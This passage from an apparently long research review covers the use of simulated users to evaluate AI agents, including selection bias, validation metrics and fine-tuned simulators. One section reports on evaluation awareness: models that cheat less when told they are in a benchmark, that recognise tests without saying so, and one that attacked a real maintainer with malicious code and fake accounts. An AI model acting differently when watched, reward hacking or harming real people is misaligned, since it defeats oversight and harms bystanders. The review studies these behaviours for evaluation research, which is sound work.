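Selection also happens across teams. Teams try many prompts, models and training recipes, publish their best results, and borrow recipes that scored well for others. The top system on a public benchmark is therefore the best scorer among everything all the teams tried. A team that tests only three versions may have started from a recipe that was already the best of hundreds, and it couldn't tell this from its own results.

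This inflation can change how systems rank, because teams that try more versions get a bigger boost. In the example with equally good versions, a team that tries 1,000 of them would score about 4 points higher than a team that tries 20, even though its system would be no better for customers.

Published results on τ²-bench are also hard to compare because they don't all use the same simulated user. Zeng and colleagues list 32 results. GPT-4.1 played the user in 11 of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 in eight, GPT-4o in two and Gemini 3 Pro in one, where it was also the system under test. The other ten have no stated user. Their own best agent scored 79.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also played the user in its training, while GPT-5 scored 80.0% with GPT-4.1. The agent trained at the higher, safer temperature, but the list gives no score for it with any other user.

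If every team used GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, scores would be easier to compare, but every team would be selecting systems that suit that model's habits. A benchmark could make scores more comparable and reduce this risk by having every team use the same set of several simulated users and replacing some of them from time to time.

### Varied users, held-out users and people

Using several simulated users helps to the extent that their habits differ. If the 20 equally good versions face five simulated users with unrelated habits, the winner's false lead in the average score falls from 5.6 points to 2.5. But if half of the variance comes from habits that all language models share and people lack, the false lead falls only to 4.3 points with five users, and to no less than 4.0 with any number of them. The shared part may be even larger, since shared error made up more than half of the variance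 when six language models answered opinion surveys.

Similarly, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that varying the simulator's settings was not enough to make four-legged robots walk in the real world. Engineers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then vary only what remained uncertain. Other robotics researchers adjust the range of settings until simulated movements match recorded real ones. For simulated users, the equivalent is to correct known faults, such as excessive patience, before adding variety. The study by Suh and colleagues also suggests that variety alone is not enough. Adding personas raised the role-play-trained assistant's score with the unseen fine-tuned user from 74.7 to 76.8, well short of the 82.8 that came from training with a fine-tuned user.

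A held-out simulated user costs little to run and can expose the worst cases, as GPT-4.1 did for the agent that had practised with a predictable customer. Suh and colleagues recommend such tests as a practical stand-in for people. A poor result is more informative than a good one. For example, if the held-out user shares half of its habit-related variance with the one used to choose the best of 20 versions, the winner will seem 2.8 points better with the held-out user but be no better with people. The held-out user should therefore come from a different model family and preferably be based on human data, and if a model does the scoring, the judge should be different too. The user also stops being held out once the developer uses it to make decisions. A developer who stops training at the step where the agent's score with GPT-4.1 peaks has used GPT-4.1 for selection and needs another user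 for the final test.

Tests with people don't lose accuracy with repeated use the way tests against one simulated user do, as long as each test recruits new participants. Individual habits differ from one group to the next, so a system can't gain much from suiting the last group. The remaining error is mostly sampling error, which more participants reduce. However, a system can still gain from suiting traits that paid participants share and customers lack, and recruiting more paid participants doesn't remove that error.

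To keep a fine-tuned simulated user up to date as training changes the assistant, Suh and colleagues suggest periodically collecting some human conversations with the updated assistant and retraining the simulated user on them. They also suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and running it for only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but the assistant may fail to learn habits that help later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question early.

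To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5.6-point difference between two versions with success rates near 70%, a company would need roughly 1,000 human conversations with each version. Testing all 20 versions this way would cost too much, but the company could test the current version and the winner before a release. If it only needs to know which version people prefer, a side-by-side comparison is cheaper. Suh and colleagues got intervals of about four points either way from some 90 people per pair, because each person made at least five choices.

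## What if the system can tell that the user is simulated?

Correcting the simulated user's behaviour is enough only if the system behaves the same with simulated users as with people. Even the same model may behave differently if it recognises that a user is simulated. For instance, it may refuse a dangerous request that it would have granted a real customer.

The system would give the same replies to identical conversations in either setting, but simulated conversations differ from real ones. A simulated customer's extra politeness won't affect a refund if the system ignores it, but it can if the system treats it as a sign of a test. An invented company name or a tool that returns implausible data can have the same effect. The outcome then needs its own selection node in the selection diagram, because the setting directly affects the system's responses. Reweighting users by their traits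 doesn't correct for this effect.

### How recognition biases a failure rate

Let $d_S$ and $d_H$ be the shares of simulated and human conversations that the system treats as tests. Let $m_1$ be its failure rate in those conversations and $m_0$ its failure rate in the others. If these two rates are the same in both settings, the simulated failure rate $F_S$ differs from the human one, $F_H$, by

$$F_S - F_H = (d_S - d_H)(m_1 - m_0).$$

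Suppose a system treats 80% of simulated conversations and 5% of human ones as tests. It gives dangerous advice in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and 5% of the rest. Overall, it gives dangerous advice in 1.8% of simulated conversations and 4.8% of human ones. A second system that treats no conversations as tests and gives dangerous advice in 3% of both kinds would look worse in simulation but be safer with people.

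The bias disappears if $d_S = d_H$ or $m_1 = m_0$. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness", but the term covers several findings that need separate evidence. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, and how well it does so puts a rough upper limit on $d_S - d_H$. It may also mention a test, or represent one internally, without being asked. Neither finding shows that the model's behaviour changes, as it must for $m_1$ to differ from $m_0$.

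### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

People can find it hard to spot a simulated user. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four people looked at 156 pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. A simple classifier did much better in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, separating real from simulated users with an accuracy of about 95% or more for all 20 models that played the user. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so this shows that the clues exist but not that a system under test picks up on them.

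*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each company did best. Many of the tests were short questions with no simulated user, so these figures describe tests in general.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, provides closer evidence. One language model, the auditor, plays the user, writes the instructions for the system under test and invents the results of its tool calls. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured Petri's realism win rate, which is how often a model shown an audit and a real conversation picks the audit as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. In audits for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), the rate was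 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor had system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The measure is somewhat unstable, since *Measuring eval awareness* found that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether it is shown first or second.

Realistic user messages alone don't solve the problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generated messages that were hard to distinguish from real WildChat messages. Whole audits were still recognisable because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations were structured unnaturally over several turns. Anthropic separates avoidable clues, such as implausible user behaviour, from clues that belong to the scenario, such as giving the model unusual authority, which an auditor has to do to test whether the model abuses it.

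### Mentioning a test without being asked

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could detect when asked and what it mentioned in its reasoning. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified finished conversations, while monitors searched the original reasoning for mentions of an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) or thoughts about oversight.

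| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only about a quarter of the scheming tests and almost never in the reward-hacking tests. Either it often recognised tests without mentioning them, or it recognised them only when asked.

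A model's internal activity can give some evidence that it recognizes a test, even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with AUCs above 0.7. But a model can represent a difference between two kinds of text without using it to decide what to do.

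Newer models mention tests much more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings by 凤凰网科技, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

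The 96% figure can't be used as $d_S$, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. The bias also depends on how often the same model raises that possibility with real users. That rate may not be negligible. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that some models mention being in a simulation even in deployment.

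### Does behaviour change?

Anthropic also looked for links between awareness of being tested and particular choices. Its investigators used readouts of internal activity to review audit transcripts, and a judge model then scored each transcript. For Mythos 5.2, awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit results.

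Researchers can directly measure how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is in a test by telling it so. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offers an easy way to cheat, adding one sentence to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The effect on the newer model is large, but peralice calls the work tentative and tried only one task. The sentence may also have hinted that cheating would count against the model, which a simulated user doesn't normally do.

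Researchers can also make the test harder to recognise. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, the more realistic audits did not produce a significantly different rate of reward hacking. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* tried another method, having the model under test criticise each move the auditor planned and then choose the most realistic version. The realism win rate tripled for three of the four models, though it stayed below 50%, and mentions of a test fell by about half. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The method also made the audits more gradual and less overt, so these changes may not be due only to the models recognising the test less often. The two Claude models may have complied more readily under gradual pressure, and GPT-5.5 may have faced milder scenarios.

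A third kind of experiment leaves the conversation unchanged and suppresses the internal activity associated with awareness. This comes closest to isolating $m_1 - m_0$, although changing a model's internal activity may have side effects. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this suppression altered safety-relevant behaviour. According to *Improving audit realism*, reducing awareness increased misaligned behaviour in Claude models, while in some other companies' models lower awareness was associated with less concerning behaviour. Anthropic described the behavioural effects as "only modest" when it released Claude Sonnet 5.

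The bias therefore seems to run in different directions in different models, and it may be growing. None of these experiments replaced a simulated user with a person while keeping every other clue the same, so it's still unclear how much of the effect would appear in a customer-service test like τ-bench.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can avoid the clues in a simulated user's messages by using messages that people wrote. Williams and colleagues take a recorded conversation between a person and an earlier model, cut it off after one of the person's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. As the table shows, GPT-5.2 classified these replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

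Williams and colleagues used replays of around 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. The estimated rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

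Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the files and services they used have since changed. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the tool results. Another model picked the imitation as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

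A replay can't show what the person would have done after the new reply. Suppose the old chatbot issued a refund immediately and the new one asks for a receipt. The customer's next recorded message is "thanks", which makes no sense as an answer. A tester can have a simulated user take over, but that brings back both the clues that the user is simulated and the errors in its behaviour. These errors can appear in the first simulated message. When the assistant challenged it, one GPT-based simulated user in the study by Huang often restated its request with words like "I meant", and about half of these restatements were insistence disguised as clarification. Showing it examples of real users' replies didn't fix this.

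In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. That supports using single replies to estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour occur. But a single reply is weak evidence about a failure that develops over ten turns, such as a chatbot gradually agreeing with a user's delusion, because every earlier reply in a replay comes from the old model. Those earlier replies may also help the new model tell that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a transcript affected how test-like it looked, even after they regenerated up to nine of the transcript's last messages.

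Replays of ordinary traffic also miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To study such a failure, a tester usually has to construct the situation, and constructed situations are the ones models are most likely to recognise as tests.

### Why a failure counts for more than a clean result

The usual worry is that a system behaves better when it recognises a test, so that $m_1$ is below $m_0$ and safety results look too good. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice to 5% of real users, but recognises 95% of simulated users and never gives them dangerous advice. It would then fail in 0.25% of simulated conversations, and a test of 500 would find no failures about 29% of the time. If the system recognised none of the simulated users, the same test would almost certainly find at least one failure.

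Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't think this provided much evidence, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When a test finds no failure, the system may be safe, it may have recognised the test, or the simulated user may never have created the conditions for a failure. A failure is stronger evidence, because even if the system recognised the test, that didn't stop it from failing.

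The main objection is that a system may behave worse when it treats the people in a test as imaginary. Then $m_1$ is above $m_0$, and a failure seen in simulation might never happen with a real person. An incident in July 2026 seems at first to fit this description. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

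If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by resuming the task just before the malicious submission, with simulated tool results. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. They suggest that the talk of simulated people was "motivated reasoning", which justified a plan the model was already following. But the re-runs were also simulations, so the model may have recognised the test and discounted the new information for that reason.

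The kind of test a model recognises also matters. A model that calls the maintainer a persona sees no real person to harm, whereas one that recognises an alignment evaluation sees that its behaviour is being assessed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that mentioned an alignment evaluation generally did not attack. The researchers think this may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better. A simulated user could suggest either idea, so a tester can't assume that recognition always makes a system look safer.

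A failure that depends on the system treating people as imaginary is still a reason for concern, because systems make that mistake with real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems after testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. However, if a system fails in 3% of simulated conversations, its failure rate with customers could be higher or lower, depending on how often it recognises simulated users and how it then behaves.

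## Do more realistic simulated users give more trustworthy results?

Researchers put much of their effort into making simulated users more lifelike, which also makes them harder for a system to recognise. But even if a simulated user's turns look like a person's, the test may not give the result it would with real people, and a test with less realistic turns may still give that result.

Suppose a shop tests two chatbots with two simulated customers. The first types "hi wheres my parcel lol" and sounds like a real customer, but it thanks both chatbots whatever they do, so they will get the same rating. The second writes stiff, formal letters that nobody would mistake for a person's, but it may well show which chatbot is better, because it gives its order number only when asked and complains if the parcel is still missing.

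*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* includes a real case of the first kind. A person had asked an AI agent for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. A simulated user then made the same request to two other agents, and the image tool failed for both. One agent drew the images in code and delivered the files. The other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

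### Realistic clicks and wrong rankings

Zerhoudi measured both properties in the study of artificial search systems, which used four simple programs to simulate users' clicks. To measure realism, Zerhoudi gave the programs the search results that real people had seen and compared the programs' clicks with theirs. The table covers 1,257 real search sessions from 2014. Click-depth distance measures how much real and simulated users differ in how far down the page they click, so 0 means they match. AUC measures how well a classifier tells real sessions from simulated ones, so a lower AUC means more realistic clicks.

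| Program | Click-depth distance | Classifier AUC | Ranking agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks by position and relevance | 0.117 | 0.577 | 0.78 |
| Ignores relevance | 0.154 | 0.747 | −0.07 |
| Reads down the list until satisfied | 0.203 | 0.768 | 0.82 |
| Imitates a language model | 0.211 | 0.804 | 0.96 |

The least realistic program gave the best ranking, and the second most realistic, which ignores relevance, gave a ranking no better than chance.

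Zerhoudi then correlated realism with ranking agreement over 48 runs, one for each combination of the four programs, two collections of real searches and six random seeds. The second collection came from the search engine AOL. For the distance measures, a negative correlation means that programs closer to real users had higher ranking agreement.

| Realism measure | Both collections | AOL only |
|---|---|---|
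| Click-depth distance | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Distance between whole sessions (Fréchet) | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Difference in types of action | −0.31 | −0.69 |
| Difference in session length | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Human-or-machine classifier | +0.09 | +0.51 |

The classifier is the usual test of whether a simulated user seems human, but its results had almost no relation to ranking agreement across the two collections ($p = 0.56$). Classifiers can succeed by using quirks in the data files, such as missing timestamps, but Zerhoudi checked for this and found no sign of it. The classifier detected real differences in behaviour that had little to do with ranking. Even the best measure, click-depth distance, accounts for only 18% of the variation in ranking agreement across both collections.

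These correlations are less certain than 48 runs would suggest, because the runs involve only four programs. They depend heavily on whether a measure places the one program that ignores relevance far from real users. In the AOL data, that program was the furthest from real users on every distance measure in the table above for which Zerhoudi gives separate results, so the correlations are strong. In the 2014 data alone, no distance measure had a significant correlation. Zerhoudi attributes this to small samples of about 200 sessions per run. But the program that ignores relevance was the second closest to real users over the full 1,257 sessions, so larger samples might not help.

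### How researchers validate simulated conversations

Conversations have no click depth, so researchers compare other features. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* summarises the task in each real conversation, has a simulated user attempt it, and compares the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, identity, knowledge and errors. Meshi and colleagues added a human-or-machine classifier and the test with a deliberately bad recommender.

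Another method lets the simulated user take over a real conversation partway through. *UXBench Pro* (2026) does this with 150 conversations and scores the continuation separately for feedback, content and style, because a simulated user can match a person's wording without matching their behaviour.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge to check whether each of a simulated user's messages fits its profile, goal and knowledge, which come from real conversations or from experts. The judge doesn't compare the messages with anything a real person wrote, so a simulated user that faithfully follows an unrealistic profile would get the top score.

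These are all measures of realism. To measure how well a simulated user predicts results with real people, researchers have to compare the two sets of results, as Dou and colleagues did with people's ratings of nine assistants. Researchers can also train a system with the simulated user and then have people use it, as Suh and colleagues did.

### Ten deliberate defects

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, published in November 2026 by researchers at UCLA and the company Arena, tests the methods used to validate simulated users. If researchers deliberately break a simulated user, a good method should give it a lower score.

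The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user in two new sessions with the same agent, one with a deliberate defect and one without.

The researchers adapted four earlier sets of measures to this kind of work and used them to score these sessions. The sets were SimulatorArena (by Dou and colleagues), VISTA, SWE-Together and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index from the larger τ-bench study. A set counted as detecting a defect if at least one of its measures fell and the 95% interval for that fall was entirely above zero.

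| Defect | What the simulated user does | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one chosen agent's errors and accepts its imperfect work | None |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Keeps asking for corrections because the profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approving broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
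| Stopping early | Leaves after at most half as many turns as the real user took | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Wrong goal | Steers towards a different product, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | VISTA |
| Missing requirements | Has no list of requirements beyond what the opening message states | SWE-Together |
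| Wrong style | Writes very differently from the real user, for example in formal prose | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Helping to debug | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Wrong language | Switches to Chinese if the real user wrote in English, and to English otherwise | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects, VISTA detected five, and the User-Sim Index detected none. The index had fewer chances to detect one, because it gives a single score for a whole group of conversations, while each of the others has several measures.

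All four measures failed to detect favouritism, the most harmful defect for a developer choosing between systems. The researchers' replacement detected it, but its result was only slightly stronger than SimulatorArena's. Agreement with the correct ranking fell by 0.04 on the new measure (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08) and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, whose interval just reached zero.

A second test separates the two more clearly. The researchers checked whether each measure could distinguish groups of normal sessions from groups in which the simulated user favoured one agent. When the defect affected all of that agent's sessions, the new measure had an AUC of 0.99, and the best earlier measure had 0.64. When it affected only a tenth of them, the new measure also did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55.

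### When a worse user gets a better score

Only one of SimulatorArena's measures detected approval of broken work, and that measure concerns writing style. When the researchers combined each set's measures into one score, the scores for SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were better for the defective users in practically every comparison (an AUC of 0.00). A simulated user that approves everything makes fewer corrections and shows less frustration, and SWE-Together counts both as improvements. A developer who used these scores to select training conversations would keep the ones where the user had accepted broken work.

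The replacement has a similar weakness. One of its measures compares how often real and simulated users do things such as report a bug or ask for a change. When half the sessions used simulated users who approved everything, this measure usually rated the mixed group as more realistic than the normal one (an AUC of 0.17). This is probably because the normal simulated users complained more than people do, so adding some that never complained brought the average closer to the human one. Cutting sessions short also made the group look more realistic, and the researchers give a similar explanation, that their normal simulated users talked for longer than people. A realistic average can therefore come from a mixture of users who are unrealistic in opposite ways.

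People reading the sessions didn't reliably spot the defects either. When shown a normal and a defective session side by side, they picked the defective one 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They did better with approval of broken work (66%) but no better than chance with front-loading. Even when the defect was a switch to Chinese, which should be obvious, accuracy was only 68% and two raters gave the same answer in just 10% of pairs. Some raters may have misunderstood the task, so the study probably understates what careful readers can do.

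The replacement detected all ten defects, but the researchers had designed both the defects and the measures. Defects are easier to catch when they are known in advance, so a fairer test would use defects chosen by someone else. The rule for detection is also easy to satisfy. With eight unrelated measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one falls by luck is $1 - 0.975^8 \approx 18\%$ for each defect.

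### Three levels and six simulated users

The replacement scores a simulated user from 0 to 100 on three levels.

The first is ranking agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions to an agent, and the agent's satisfaction score is

$$\frac{\text{acceptances} + \text{endings} - \text{corrections} - \text{rejections}}{\text{all labelled reactions and endings}}.$$

The researchers rank the agents by this score and compare the order, and the gaps between agents, with a reference ranking.

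The second level compares simulated and real users as groups on what they do, how much they write, how they react after an agent makes an error, and how much of the information in the conversation comes from them. The third compares each simulated session with the real session it is based on, to check whether the user kept the same goal, requirements, style and standards. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels.

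The researchers used this to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions from 348 people, in 23 languages. Three were general models that played users based on the extracted profiles. Two followed the methods of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the sixth was the trained user model from MIMESIS.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Groups | Individuals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
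| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulated user was best on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulated user ranked nine agents most accurately, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order (τ = 0.67). Sonnet 5 got 26 right, although it was closer to real users on the other two levels, group and individual scores. Across the six simulated users, the rank correlation between ranking and group scores is about −0.06. The correlation between ranking and individual scores is about 0.5, but with only six simulated users that could easily be chance.

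The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 separate sessions per agent with real users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, and the real users didn't rate the agents themselves. If the model mislabels sarcasm as praise in both groups, the two rankings could agree and both be wrong. The ranking score therefore measures agreement with the model's labels of real users' reactions, which may differ from what those users thought of the agents.

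### Why a stronger model may be a worse user

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that the usual way of training language models works against their ability to imitate people, so the most capable models may not be the best at it. Developers train models to be helpful, which makes them agreeable and uniform, and then test them on completing tasks and following instructions. Few tests reward a model for being as terse, forgetful or stubborn as a real user.

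*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was little better than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, at passing for a particular person. GPT-5's replies were long and heavily hedged, like an assistant's.

A strong model playing a user may also give the agent more technical help than a real person would. In one session from the ten-defect study, a real user complained that an app was "just like not updating". GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the same user, named a faulty piece of code and told the agent which calls to fix. Terra included code in its turns about three and a half times as often as people did. An agent that succeeds with that help might fail with a customer who can only describe what is on the screen.

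Strong models do stick to the task better. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with fine-tuned simulated users on 2,000 tasks drawn from real chatbot conversations. The table shows how much of the task the simulated user conveyed, how often the conversation passed as human, and how often it was "valid". A valid conversation had to pass as human, convey at least 80% of the task, end properly, and avoid basic faults such as copying the instructions.

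| User | Task conveyed | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-played | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuned only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0, after further training | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed more of the task than UserLM-8B but rarely sounded human. Two of the other general models revealed 70% to 77% of the task in their first message, compared with 56% for people.

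### Persona prompts and profiles from real conversations

The easiest way to improve a simulated user is to change its prompt. Dou and colleagues tested whether persona prompts made simulated users write more like people and whether they brought results closer to those from real users. Their profiles made the messages more like people's, but in the tutoring test, a simulated user with no profile came slightly closer to real users' ranking of the nine assistants. Instructions to behave like a person can also make a simulated user worse, as they did for GPT-5-mini in the larger τ-bench study. Models tend to exaggerate the behavior they are told to show, and each model does so differently.

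In RealUserSim, as described in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a language model reads real conversations and writes profiles for the simulated user's prompt, containing demographic details, instructions about behaviour and sample messages. The method produced 7,275 profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. In a test on 600 conversations, these profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones on five kinds of behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%. That is a large improvement in likeness, but it doesn't by itself show that results are more trustworthy, and more than half of the behaviour still didn't match.

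A high score on this kind of test isn't enough to make a simulated user's results trustworthy. Phan and colleagues report that the MIMESIS model scored 94.0 out of 100 on RealUserSim's fidelity test, while Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the other models they tried, scored 80.6. Yet MIMESIS had the lowest ranking agreement of the six simulated users in the ten-defect study. The comparison may have been unfair, because MIMESIS received only the agent's messages, while the profile-based users could also inspect the agent's files. A simulated user that can't open the files has little chance of detecting that the promised logo is missing.

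*CUEing User Simulators* proposes learning a numerical summary of each user's behaviour and turning it into instructions. The method can generate new kinds of user as well as copy recorded ones. According to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, the researchers judged the method by whether simulated users reproduced the successes and failures of real conversations, which is a test of results.

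### Fine-tuning on what people wrote

Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained their simulated users on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chatbot conversations, Reddit threads and psychology experiments. This was far more human behaviour than earlier projects had used. They started from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so that training would not have to undo an assistant's habits. This stage of training alone raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average score on their 23 tests of human simulation from 26.9 to 41.1 out of 100.

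The finished model, OSim-8B, also did well playing a τ-bench customer, a role it had not been trained for. It scored 93.2 for reactions to errors on the User-Sim Index, close to the 93.5 that people score when compared with other people. But that part of the index only counts words, so the score doesn't show whether the model expresses frustration at the right moments. Like the 23 tests, this result is evidence that OSim-8B resembles people, but it doesn't show that the model gives systems the scores that people would.

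Fine-tuning does have some evidence from real people, who modestly preferred the assistant that Suh and colleagues had trained with a fine-tuned simulated user.

### Training to be indistinguishable from people

A person could answer the same message in many ways, so training a model to reproduce the exact reply in a transcript may be too narrow a goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reward a model for replies that could have come from that person. A judge model reads the person's earlier messages, a real reply and a generated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which reply is more likely to be real. They cap the reward at 5 because a generated reply that seems more human than the real one is probably exploiting a flaw in the judge.

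They also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. The table shows how often people chose the generated one instead.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for being indistinguishable | 57% | 50% |

The researchers treat a higher score as better, but a perfect imitation would score 50%, because people would choose its replies over the real ones half the time. On Reddit, the new reward improved the model's score from 41% to 50%, though the reward for similar content did equally well. In chatbot conversations, the fine-tuned model already scored 49%, and the new reward took it above 50%, perhaps because its replies fitted people's idea of how a person writes.

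Gul and colleagues use a small classifier as the judge. They retrain it every 25 steps on the simulated user's latest conversations, so that the simulated user can't settle on one trick that fools it. When they left the classifier unchanged, the simulated user learned to fool it by keeping its messages within a narrow range of lengths. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed as human in the final tests, compared with 42.0% when the training included no reward for sounding natural. Two rewards based on language-model judges also did worse than no reward, at 14.0% and 24.5%.

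With the retrained classifier, the share of valid conversations rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, mostly because more conversations stayed on task. A conversation counted as human if it passed at least one of three detectors. After the further training, the average human score from a commercial detector rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. But a detector trained specifically to recognise this simulated user gave the conversations an average probability of being real of 9.4%, down from 25.3%. Detectors of this kind gave real conversations an average of 96.4%.

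Both teams judged their simulated users by how closely they resembled real people, and Gul and colleagues also checked whether the simulated users stuck to the task. Neither team tested whether the trained simulated users give an AI system the same score that people would, or whether a system trained with them works better for people. Zerhoudi's results with the human-or-machine classifier are a reason not to assume either, because this kind of training rewards simulated users for fooling such a classifier.

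## How can a small human sample correct a large simulated one?

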